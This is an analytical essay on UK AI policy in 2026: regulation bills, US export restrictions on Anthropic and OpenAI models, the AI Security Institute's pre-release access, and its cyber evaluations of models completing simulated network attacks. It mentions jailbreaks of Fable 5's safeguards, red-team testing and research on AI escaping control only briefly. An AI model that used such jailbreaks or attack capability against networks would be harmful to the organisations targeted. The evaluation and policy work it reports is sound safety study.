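Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has promoted an AI regulation bill since 2023. His original version would have created an AI Authority to coordinate the existing regulators and look for gaps between them. Businesses that develop, deploy or use AI would have had to appoint an AI officer, and anyone training a model would have had to give the Authority a record of the third-party data they used. Peers debated his ideas on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). One speaker said the UK had held back from regulating for fear of impeding growth, and argued that regulation and growth were compatible.

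Under Holmes's original bill, the state could have asked an American company about its training data and made it label its products for British customers. The bill gave the Authority no express power to demand an unreleased model or halt a launch, so it would have done more to protect artists and consumers than to address concerns about biological weapons.

Sobel has also proposed banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. The campaign group ControlAI has drafted a bill to prohibit it. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support Sobel's ban, and that the government said it was not the right approach.

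A ban would make the UK's position clear, but it would directly cover only companies' work in the UK. The state could stop Google DeepMind from building such a system in London. It could also bar a foreign developer from offering one to British customers, but the developer could build it abroad, and the danger that campaigners fear would still reach the UK. Supporters could reply that somebody has to go first and that a British ban would be a model for a treaty. Even then, officials would need to know when a system in training was approaching the forbidden level, so a ban would depend on the same access and inspection powers that Byrne's committee found missing.

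### Whether powers would cost candour and talent

In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) described the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. The main objection to new powers is that they could make developers less candid with the institute. The institute could also lose staff, because researchers who joined to do science may not want to spend their time on enforcement.

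Supporters of regulation reply that the powers can go to a separate regulator. The institute would continue its research and talks with developers, and the regulator would issue orders and fines. This fits the reasoning of Byrne's committee, which wanted to strengthen the institute's voluntary relationships and its access to talent. The American scheme for pilots similarly separates NASA from the aviation regulator.

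The separation works less well for staffing. A regulator that could not understand frontier models would have to trust either the companies or the institute, so it would need its own experts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute already recruits such experts on lower salaries than the private sector pays. A second public body would compete for the same few people. The regulator could borrow the institute's staff, but then developers would deal with the same people in both roles, which would largely defeat the purpose of separating them.

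How candid developers are with the institute depends on what it tells the regulator. If it had to pass on everything it learned, developers would be as guarded with the institute as with the regulator. If it passed on nothing, officials might approve a model that their colleagues knew to be dangerous. Parliament could keep the institute's findings confidential with exceptions, as the pilots' scheme does. The institute would have to tell the regulator about any finding that crossed a threshold of danger set in law. Developers might then become more guarded about the worst risks, which would be a real loss, but a frank warning about a biological weapon is of little use if nobody who hears it can delay the model's release.

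## The view that dependence on the United States rules independence out

Any British AI law would apply mainly to companies that answer to another government. Some people therefore think the debate about legal powers matters less than it seems, because the United States could undo whatever the UK decided. The argument runs like this:

1. The most capable models, the chips they run on and the cloud services that deliver them are American.
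2. The US government can direct the companies that own them.
3. British security and trade depend on the United States.
4. So a British AI policy lasts only while the US government permits it.

Chi Onwurah set out much of this case in a March 2026 Commons debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026). She wanted ministers to make a plan, though, and did not think the UK's position was hopeless.

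### American models, chips and cloud services

The first premise is mostly true. Onwurah cited the competition authority's finding that Amazon has 40–50% of the British cloud market and Microsoft another 30%. Of the 50 most promising private AI companies Forbes listed in April 2026, 44 had their headquarters in the United States and one in the UK (House of Lords Library, 2026). *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper by Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%.

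Hosting data centres gives the UK only limited control over them. The University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026) reports that the UK hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Foreign cloud companies run most of the machines through a "control plane", the software that manages them and controls who can use them. Amro Awad, one of the researchers, said the servers could become unusable if those companies or their governments restricted access.

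Not all advanced AI work is done in the United States. China produces strong open-weight models, many of Gemini's researchers work in London, and Taiwan's factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. The UK could not easily replace Taiwanese chips, but nobody thinks that British AI policy needs Taiwan's approval. Relying on a foreign supplier gives that supplier's government control only if it is able and willing to cut off the supply, so dependence on the United States is weak evidence on its own that the UK can't pursue its own AI safety agenda.

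### What the US government can order

American law gives the US government several ways to cut off a foreign customer. Onwurah pointed to the foreign direct product rule, which lets the US restrict advanced chips and AI software even when they are made abroad with American technology. The US can also cut a British company off from American cloud services and AI tools by adding it to the "entity list". The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025), at Cambridge, adds that cloud companies reserve the right in their terms of use to end a service in line with US foreign policy.

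These powers have affected individuals. Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, lost his Microsoft email account after the US sanctioned him in 2025. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court itself.

Whether Washington would do this to a whole allied country is less clear. In August 2025 Matthias Bauer, who directs a European trade policy think tank, was "highly sceptical" that the Trump administration would use a "kill switch" on digital services in Europe or the UK. Ten months later the US briefly barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. Onwurah told the Commons that this proved "there is actually a kill switch", according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026). Both may be right, because holding back a few new models for some weeks does the United States fairly little harm, whereas shutting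 down an ally's cloud services would give every foreign customer of Amazon and Microsoft a reason to look elsewhere.

American companies also don't always do what their government wants. techUK's *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* describes a dispute in February 2026 in which Anthropic said current AI systems were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The US government disagreed, and its military faced losing a system it used across its operations. But foreign governments have to worry about export controls, which are far harder for a company to defy than a contract is to turn down.

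The argument depends mostly on its second premise, that the US government can direct these companies. If it could not, the UK would be dealing with ordinary foreign businesses that want British customers and often value British testing.

### Security and trade

The Department for Business and Trade put trade with the United States at £331 billion in 2025, or 17% of the UK's total. Byrne writes in *Build, don't beg* that more than a million people in Britain work for American firms. The UK also relies on American intelligence, and its nuclear submarines carry American-made missiles.

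This dependence has probably already changed British policy on medicines. Onwurah told MPs in July 2026 that a pharmaceutical agreement with the US had secured tariff exemptions but appeared to include significant commitments on domestic policy. She objected that the needs of British patients should drive decisions about NHS spending and drug prices. A government under similar pressure could give up an AI law for a trade deal.

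On technology, however, the UK has kept to its own policies. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) notes that the UK kept its digital services tax, which falls largely on American companies, despite US pressure. In June 2026 the UK also announced a ban on social media for under-16s that went further than Australia's, and the US Embassy warned that the rules would burden American firms.

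In December 2025 the US suspended the Tech Prosperity Deal, an agreement on technology and investment, reportedly in part because of disputes over the tax and online safety. The Lords Library reports that President Trump then threatened the UK with a "big tariff" over the tax in April 2026. But the tax, which raised £808 million in 2024–25, is still in place. The fourth step of the argument is therefore too strong. The US can penalise the UK for a policy, but the UK can keep the policy if it is willing to accept the penalties.

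AI testing is harder to protect from US pressure than a tax. The UK can collect the tax as long as companies that want to do business with British users comply, but testing an unreleased model requires a company to provide access, and the US government would lose little by forbidding that. The dependence argument is strong against independent access to models and weaker against independent rules for products sold in the UK. It is weakest against an independent research agenda, because Washington cannot easily stop British researchers from choosing their own topics.

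### Staying close to Washington

Some people conclude from this dependence that the UK should stay close to the United States. Chatham House calls this the reflex of British technology policy for two decades, and says British governments have expected access to markets and frontier technology, shared intelligence, investment, and high-level influence for Britain's AI governance institutions in return. On this view, a separate AI policy would put these benefits at risk. It would also do little for safety, because a British declaration or ban does not change what a company trains in California.

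The most discussed example is the Paris AI summit of February 2025. France and India, the hosts, persuaded dozens of countries to sign a declaration in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. China signed, but the US and the UK did not, as Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*.

British ministers agreed with much of the declaration but felt that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with the harder questions about national security. They did not repeat Vance's complaint about regulation. The UK did sign the summit's agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. "This isn't about the US," a spokesperson said, according to BusinessCloud. Alex Norris, a minister, said the government made decisions "based on what's best for the British people" (LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’* (2025)).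 Five months later Twycross (2025), a minister in the Lords, repeated the official explanation almost word for word in a letter to a peer.

Critics were unconvinced by the UK's reasons for not signing the international AI declaration. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. The fact-checking charity Full Fact argued in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the decision had damaged Britain's reputation.

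The two governments stated quite different objections. Vance feared too much regulation, while the UK complained that the text didn't cover security enough. This difference gives some support to the claim that the UK decided independently. But it doesn't explain why the UK refused to sign a non-binding text that it mostly agreed with, when it could have signed and published its reservations. It is plausible that the UK refused partly to avoid a quarrel with an administration that had been in office for three weeks, though no published document shows this.

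If the refusal was meant to please Washington, the benefits did not last. The Tech Prosperity Deal followed in September 2025, but the US suspended it three months later. The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models applied to British users just as they did to other foreigners. Supporters of staying close can reply that an unfriendly Britain would have done worse, and that only Washington could lift the restrictions. This is reasonable, but it means that closeness only lets the UK make its case and does not guarantee a result. Byrne concluded that the relationship was no longer predictable and that Britain should stop exhausting itself by "haggling for new deals".

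A separate UK policy also puts some parts of the relationship with the United States at more risk than others. In the disputes over tax and online safety, the public threats concerned tariffs and investment, not an end to intelligence-sharing, though an outsider can't rule out private threats. The claim that a separate policy brings little safety is also much truer of a declaration than of testing, because when the institute finds a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it, users in both countries benefit.

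### Building British capability

Some, including the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, draw the opposite conclusion, that the UK should make itself less dependent. The council warned that without urgent action the country could become merely a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*). The trade body UKAI went further and spoke of a "vassal state" (Woollacott, 2026, *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*), though British AI companies would benefit from a policy of buying British.

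Ministers accept a milder version of this view. In the March debate, Narayan defined technology sovereignty as "strategic leverage", enough to secure the technology the country needs and protect its wider interests. He said the country should first get enough of the critical inputs, such as chips, then buy them from several suppliers so that it could bargain better, and finally "build British". Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, took a similar line the next month in her speech *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026). She said that Britain should become an "indispensable partner" to other countries, and that none of this would weaken its relationship with the US.

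Onwurah said wryly that, on the leverage theory, Google may be less inclined to switch off ChatGPT when Britain sides with Denmark over Greenland if the UK leads on protein folding. ChatGPT is OpenAI's product, not Google's, but her argument doesn't depend on that. Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* says her committee's July report used the restrictions on Anthropic to argue that leverage might not be enough. The quality of British science may not matter to an American president worried about national security.

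Think tanks that favour more capability mostly reject self-sufficiency. Song and colleagues argue that it is too expensive, too slow and impossible for most countries. They define sovereignty as agency, meaning a state's ability to make deliberate choices while depending on others. They warn that refusing foreign frontier models would weaken a country, because its economy and public services would fall behind. They also distrust the "sovereign" cloud packages that technology companies now sell, which can appear to give a country control while deepening its dependence.

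### How much capability would be enough

Song and colleagues think a country needs a baseline of domestic computing power for health care, core public administration and national security. They think most countries cannot match the frontier and do not need to. Chatham House similarly recommends enough computing power under British control for "critical inference", meaning running models for essential purposes, which takes far fewer resources than training them. Any surplus computing power would go to start-ups, universities and projects shared with other middle powers.

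The Oxford researchers also want British control of the computers behind critical national functions, but they doubt this is enough. They propose that middle powers jointly develop advanced models, since none is likely to reach the frontier alone.

The government has not decided whether the UK needs a British large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. When Onwurah asked Narayan, he said there was no "binary answer" and suggested that smaller models might do for some purposes. In July the technology secretary told Onwurah's committee that she wanted sovereign capability in frontier models as well as chips and computing power. In the autumn Narayan said that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK. In the openDemocracy article *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) quotes the lawyer John Buyers as saying that Narayan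 was overstating the law. Developers may train on material they own or have licensed, but they risk being sued by the owners if they use unlicensed material. A government that wants British frontier models would still have to resolve this copyright problem.

The modest target is achievable, but it would do less for AI safety than for the continuity of public services. If the US cut off its newest models, a hospital could keep working by running an open-weight model on British-controlled computers. Those computers would not let the institute examine an unreleased model in San Francisco, and the UK would still need foreign chips to replace them. The benefit to safety policy would be indirect, because ministers who knew that essential services could survive a cut-off would have less to fear from passing a law that the US government disliked.

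Evaluating AI is a capability too, and the UK already has it in the institute, as Narayan (2026) pointed out in an April letter to Onwurah. According to the techUK article, control depends more on whether you can test a system under real operating conditions than on where the data is stored.

### The criticism that security crowded out other harms

Some critics argue that the institute's independence is already compromised, because its choice of risks reflects what American companies and the US government care about. They point to February 2025, when the institute took its new name and dropped its work on bias within days of the Paris summit. Invezz's *Lockstep with US?* noted that Kyle's emphasis on growth and security echoed Vance's speech, and that the government announced a partnership with Anthropic at the same time. The institute had previously invited grant applications on the societal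 risks it was now dropping. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied that it had focused on security "from the start".

Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, feared that superficial evaluation "under the banner of security" would clear AI systems for military use before they were ready. She wanted evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". She did not accuse Washington of setting the AI Security Institute's priorities.

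Breese describes British legislators as torn between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harm. Her examples of harms that don't depend on superintelligence include damage to mental health and a false AI-generated intelligence report that could have led to a military escalation. A minister who spends the week on rogue AI agents has less time for a benefits claimant whom an algorithm has wrongly rejected. Developers may also be more comfortable discussing hypothetical catastrophes than the faults of products they already sell, although some security risks are no longer hypothetical.

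There is little evidence that Washington chose the institute's priorities. DSIT made national security a central reason for the institute in 2023, when Joe Biden was president. Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, but the institute went on studying how AI might escape human control. If it were simply following the Trump administration, it would probably have dropped that work first.

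A state body also has good reason to concentrate on security. The risks are real, as the institute found when it confirmed Anthropic's claim that Mythos could discover unknown flaws in software. Some security tests also need the state's secret knowledge, whereas researchers outside government can test a recruitment tool for racial bias without it, provided they have access to the tool and suitable data.

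This is a good defence of the institute's priorities, but it depends on someone else dealing with the other harms, and the department Kyle expected to do so no longer exists.

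## Who decides whether the institute sees a new model

Until June 2026, the companies decided whether the institute could test an unreleased model. Since then, the US government has also decided, whenever it has chosen to get involved. British ministers have never been able to require that access.

### Promises and patchy access, 2023–24

At the Bletchley summit, Sunak announced that leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, had agreed to work with governments on testing new models before release. The agreement was not legally binding and left practical questions open. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that companies were pressing the institute to explain what its tests involved, how long they would take and what would happen if they found a risk. Two months later Politico reported that most of the big developers had still not let the institute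 test their newest models before launch.

Access improved in the summer of 2024. Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it that June. The British and American institutes had already agreed to work together, and before the end of the year they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In each case the developer gave access voluntarily. Because the US government was a partner in the joint tests, the question of what would happen if it objected to British testing had not yet come up.

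### Early access to Mythos and Fable

The institute probably had its best access in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic let it test Mythos. Mythos 5 followed in June, along with Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards meant for the general public. A minister told the Lords that the institute was "one of only a handful of organisations" to have both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's record. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supports this account, describing how the institute, the US government, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours between them attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

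On 2 June, a week before Fable came out, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cyber security. Under the order, the federal government asks developers to give it certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other organisations, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). An earlier version had allowed 90 days. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the reviews would cover only models that were a real step up in hacking ability.

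*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, points out that the American preview comes before any other "trusted partner" gets access, and that a classified threshold determines which models it covers. The order therefore put the institute behind American agencies, and British officials could not tell from the published text which models were affected. The order only requested the preview, though RUSI added that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded".

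### June: the order to cut off foreigners

On 12 June, ten days after the request, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. Anthropic had launched the models three days earlier. It said it could comply only by switching both off for everyone, and it did so.

There is no doubt that the order was issued. Anthropic announced it the same day, Reuters saw a copy of the letter, and a US official confirmed to Bloomberg, in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), that the Commerce Department had sent it. It is less certain who wanted the order, because most of the account comes from an unnamed US official who spoke to Axios for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). In this account, Lutnick acted at Trump's direction,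 and when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called back to say that the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

The government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found one and warned the administration. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 security specialists signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The institute had just spent weeks testing those safeguards and presumably had a view, but Axios's account of the talks that followed names half a dozen American agencies and no British one.

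The institute had finished its tests before the launch, but its British staff were foreign nationals, so under the order they could no longer use a model that was already on sale. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says such restrictions shut out safety institutes outside the US, among others. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days.

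The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* repeats a Telegraph story that Keir Starmer's government, then in its last weeks, spent the weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, and the UK never got it. On the record, the minister in the Lords said only that the UK was in touch with the US government and that it was not for her to discuss American export decisions.

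The US government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a group of trusted American companies and agencies. On 30 June it lifted the restrictions, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. According to the official who spoke to Axios, CAISI and the National Security Agency had meanwhile told Anthropic that its first fixes weren't good enough, and the company had to make more. Although CAISI has a fraction of the British institute's budget, it helped decide when British customers could use the model again.

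Export specialists told Reuters that the order had a weak legal basis, because customers use these models remotely and nothing physically leaves the United States. A court might have agreed, but Anthropic complied and negotiated, and a foreign government that wants access during such a dispute can't wait for a judgment.

### July: a say over each list of customers

Access to the models returned on new terms, with the Commerce Department keeping the power to withdraw it again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). In late June, OpenAI had also restricted its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of partners at the administration's request, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Broadband Breakfast. The company said it had agreed to let the administration screen the model's users,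 according to Ruwitch's *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic’s most advanced AI model*.

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was now deciding which organisations could have new frontier models from Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak give selected organisations early access to models that are good at finding security flaws. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies now needed government approval for their lists of partners. The White House called the arrangement voluntary.

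OpenAI's own statement is the best evidence, and it makes CNBC's broader claim believable. Companies are also less free to refuse a "voluntary" request once a government has shown that it can switch off a company's best product at a few hours' notice. RUSI notes that Anthropic was in an especially weak position to refuse, because the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year. After July, a developer that wanted to send the institute a new model had good reason to ask the US government first.

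### September: Mythos 5.1 and the request to wait

In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). According to Kelly (2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*), this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. De Zoete acknowledged that the institute had not had access.

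Anthropic's announcement said that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was coordinating with the US government to include more partners, some of them foreign. The company itself withheld the model, but its wording suggests that the government set the limits, although, unlike in June, nobody has published an order.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were one person familiar with the matter and one senior US official, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according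 to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The White House and the companies either declined to comment or did not reply.

All three sources were anonymous, but they came from both governments and agreed with one another, and Narayan later spoke openly about the effort to keep access. It is safe to treat the request as real. Its exact wording and date are unknown.

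The senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy was older than the report, which would explain why Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. It is harder to believe that the policy covered every new model, since British and American testers had both worked on Fable before its launch. Perhaps the Americans went first, but more likely the policy dates from the summer.

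The request reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). OpenAI and Anthropic launched all three on 22 September, the day Burnham met Trump at the United Nations and two days before Politico's story. By the time the public learned of the request, anyone in the UK could presumably use those models. The institute had lost the period before the launch, when a warning could still have changed what went on sale.

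### October: the reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind. American developers could again give the institute early access without getting into trouble with their government, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), which also follows the Telegraph, lists the developers as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic in September, so it isn't clear whether the institute ever lost access to Google's models.

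Narayan confirmed the news publicly the next day. Trump's representatives and the two American companies did not immediately reply to Reuters, so the public confirmation comes from the British side.

The institute lost access for longer than the 17 days usually cited. That figure is the time between Politico's story and the Telegraph's. On 9 September, 32 days before the reversal, the press was already reporting that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without a British test.

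Washington may have given way for several reasons. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reports that Narayan himself said the UK had worked closely with the US and gave some credit to the King's gathering of ministers and technology executives. As a minister, Narayan has an obvious interest in this explanation. Reuters saw a softer American attitude to AI safety in general. Two days before the reversal, Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. Another possibility is that the American agencies had finished securing their own systems, which was the stated purpose of making the British wait.

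The public evidence doesn't settle which of these mattered most, but comparing October with June helps a little. In June the US refused to make an exception for the UK and lifted its ban for everybody once its own agencies were satisfied. In October it changed a policy that affected the British institute in particular, while British ministers were asking it to. October is therefore better evidence that British diplomacy can work.

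Neither government has published the terms, which are as unclear as the reasons. It matters a great deal whether the institute now gets a model at the same time as CAISI or only after CAISI has finished, and whether the White House can still hold back a model it considers especially sensitive. Press reports of the reversal don't mention June's executive order, which calls for an American preview before anyone else's. Narayan said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

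Butcher called the reversal "a big win for the UK". It was, but it only restored the arrangement that existed in the spring, under which companies may share a model if they want to. It is now clear that the US government can interrupt this sharing with a request.

### What a US-first rule would cost

Suppose a developer finishes a model 42 days before its planned release, and American agencies take the full 30 days mentioned in the executive order before anyone else may see it. The institute then has 12 days with the model. If the developer needs the last week to fix whatever the testers find, only five of those days are useful for testing.

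| Time from finished model to release | Days left after a 30-day US review | Days left if the developer also needs a week for fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0 | 0 |
| 6 weeks | 12 | 5 |
| 8 weeks | 26 | 19 |

The earlier version of the order included a 90-day review, so a developer would have had to finish a model 13 weeks before release to give the institute one day with it.

Automated tests of what a model can do may fit into 12 days, but attacking its safeguards is slower because people have to try an approach, see how it fails and think of another. Ten testers working eight hours every day could put in 3,360 hours over six weeks but only 960 over 12 days. Some jailbreaks turn up only after a long search, so the hours the institute loses at the end may be the most valuable.

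A developer could postpone its launch to give British testers more time, but Sacks praised the 30-day limit because it would let companies comply "without delaying new model releases". If he is right, the American review takes up time in the existing gap between finishing a model and releasing it, when British testers had also been doing their work.

The figures are a worst case in one respect, because 30 days is the maximum and many models may not need a review. The institute would lose nothing if both countries tested a model side by side, as they did in 2024. If it tested last, it would at least see a version closer to the one customers will use.

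British networks also have some protection while the Americans have priority. British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, so when an American agency finds a flaw and the manufacturer fixes it, British users can install the fix too. The executive order sets up a clearing house to coordinate these searches and distribute the patches. It can do little for systems that only the UK uses, and for those the British would have to wait their turn.

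### What the UK can test without asking

Open-weight models are the main exception. The institute can run its own copies for as long as it likes and remove the safeguards itself, and neither the developer nor the US government can take those copies away.

The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If the current gap also applied to Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, models with similar hacking ability would have become free to download between August and November.

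Mythos may have been too far ahead of its rivals for this to hold. RUSI also cautions that open-weight models have been catching up on cyber benchmarks while closed models keep an advantage in the hardest part, reasoning out how to exploit a flaw. The institute's figure is only for hacking, and the gap could be wider or narrower for biology or for a model's ability to deceive its operators.

The delay also gives the UK some warning. An institute that sees a closed model a month before launch has five to eight months to prepare before criminals can download something equally capable and strip out its safeguards. If it first sees the model on launch day, it still has four to seven months. Losing early access therefore reduces the UK's warning about open-weight models by a fairly small amount. When the delay shrinks, the UK gets less warning, even though the institute can then study nearly up-to-date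 models without anyone's consent. Narayan said in his October speech that the spread of openly distributed models makes it "impossible to be an isolated island".

The institute can also test a closed model after its release by using it as any customer would. It can measure what the model does, publish the results, warn British companies and tell the developer about flaws, which the developer can often fix quickly. For an ordinary release, later testing can replace much of the institute's work before release.

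Testing a model after release is better in one respect, because testers can learn from real attacks that they might never have thought to try in a laboratory. In late 2025, for example, a Chinese state-sponsored group built its own software around a commercially available model and used it to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. RUSI notes that the developers themselves describe many pre-release evaluations as harmless stand-ins for real attacks, with results that depend heavily on the tools testers give the model.

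If the institute tests a model as an ordinary customer, it has to wait until launch day. Attackers can start then too, so the institute loses its head start against anyone who finds a way round the safeguards. It also can't ask for the version without safeguards, which testers need to find out what a model could do in the wrong hands, and the developer can close its account.

The institute cannot rely on testing a model later if there is no general release. Anthropic made Mythos 5.1 available only to chosen American organisations, so the institute could not get access by buying a subscription. Developers and the US government are most likely to restrict in this way the release of unusually dangerous models, which are the ones the institute most needs to see. June's order showed that even a model on general sale can become unavailable to British testers overnight.

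Later testing also can't reveal what a company has discovered with a model it keeps to itself. Suppose an unreleased model found a mathematical weakness in the cryptography that secures online payments. British specialists might well be able to check the finding, but only after the company or the US government told them about it, and British banks could not start replacing the faulty algorithm until then. Testing open-weight models would probably not help in time, since those models might take months to find the same weakness.

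## Whether the institute's testing changes what developers and governments do

The institute got its early access back in October 2026, but access is worth little to the UK unless somebody acts on what the testers find. Somebody might act in a small way, as when a developer closes a loophole, or in a large one, as when a government passes a law. The possible effects form a rough ladder:

1. The institute finds a flaw or a dangerous ability.
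2. The developer fixes the flaw before release.
3. The developer delays the release or limits who can use the model.
4. The British government changes its policy.
5. Other governments change theirs.

Larger effects of the institute's testing usually require somebody to give up more, and they are harder to prove. Anyone can read a published test result, but crediting the institute with a new policy means showing that ministers wouldn't have adopted it anyway. Testing can also have a larger effect without first having every smaller one. For instance, a test result could lead the government to spend more on hospital cyber security without delaying any model.

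### What the tests have found

The institute has published more about hacking, which it has tracked since 2023, than about any other subject. It uses two main kinds of test. In a "capture the flag" challenge, which tests one skill at a time, a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden data. A cyber range is a whole practice network, where the model must link dozens of steps into a complete attack.

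AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers the first version of Mythos, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. The institute then gave it ten attempts at "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview completed the attack three times, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

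The practice company was an easy target because it had no staff defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access, but would not say whether it could beat good defences. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure is little evidence of whether it could attack the equipment.

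The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* quantified the trend. AISI first estimated how long a human expert would need for each of its narrower hacking tasks, by timing people on more than a third of them and asking experts to estimate the rest. It then worked out the length of task at which each model succeeded 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and fitted a curve to the results for the best models of each period.

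In February 2026 the curve showed the length doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The previous November, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Over a year, the length would nearly triple at the November rate and grow almost sixfold at the February one.

The estimate is based on few models and includes only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, but leaving out any one model still gives a result between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Figures from METR, an American non-profit that measures AI abilities, imply a similar 4.2 months for software tasks. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend by so much that the institute could hardly measure them, with Mythos Preview solving all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

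The institute needed harder tests, so it built several more ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for the hardest of them. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in, so the models had to find one. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports the number of runs and that an unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth.

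| Practice network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version tested | none |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
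| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The samples are small, so luck alone could explain the difference between three and six successes in ten attempts. A model that failed one attack in five would still have about a 7% chance of completing 12 in a row. But luck can't plausibly explain why GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeded on Zero Energy while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had introduced only in June, never did.

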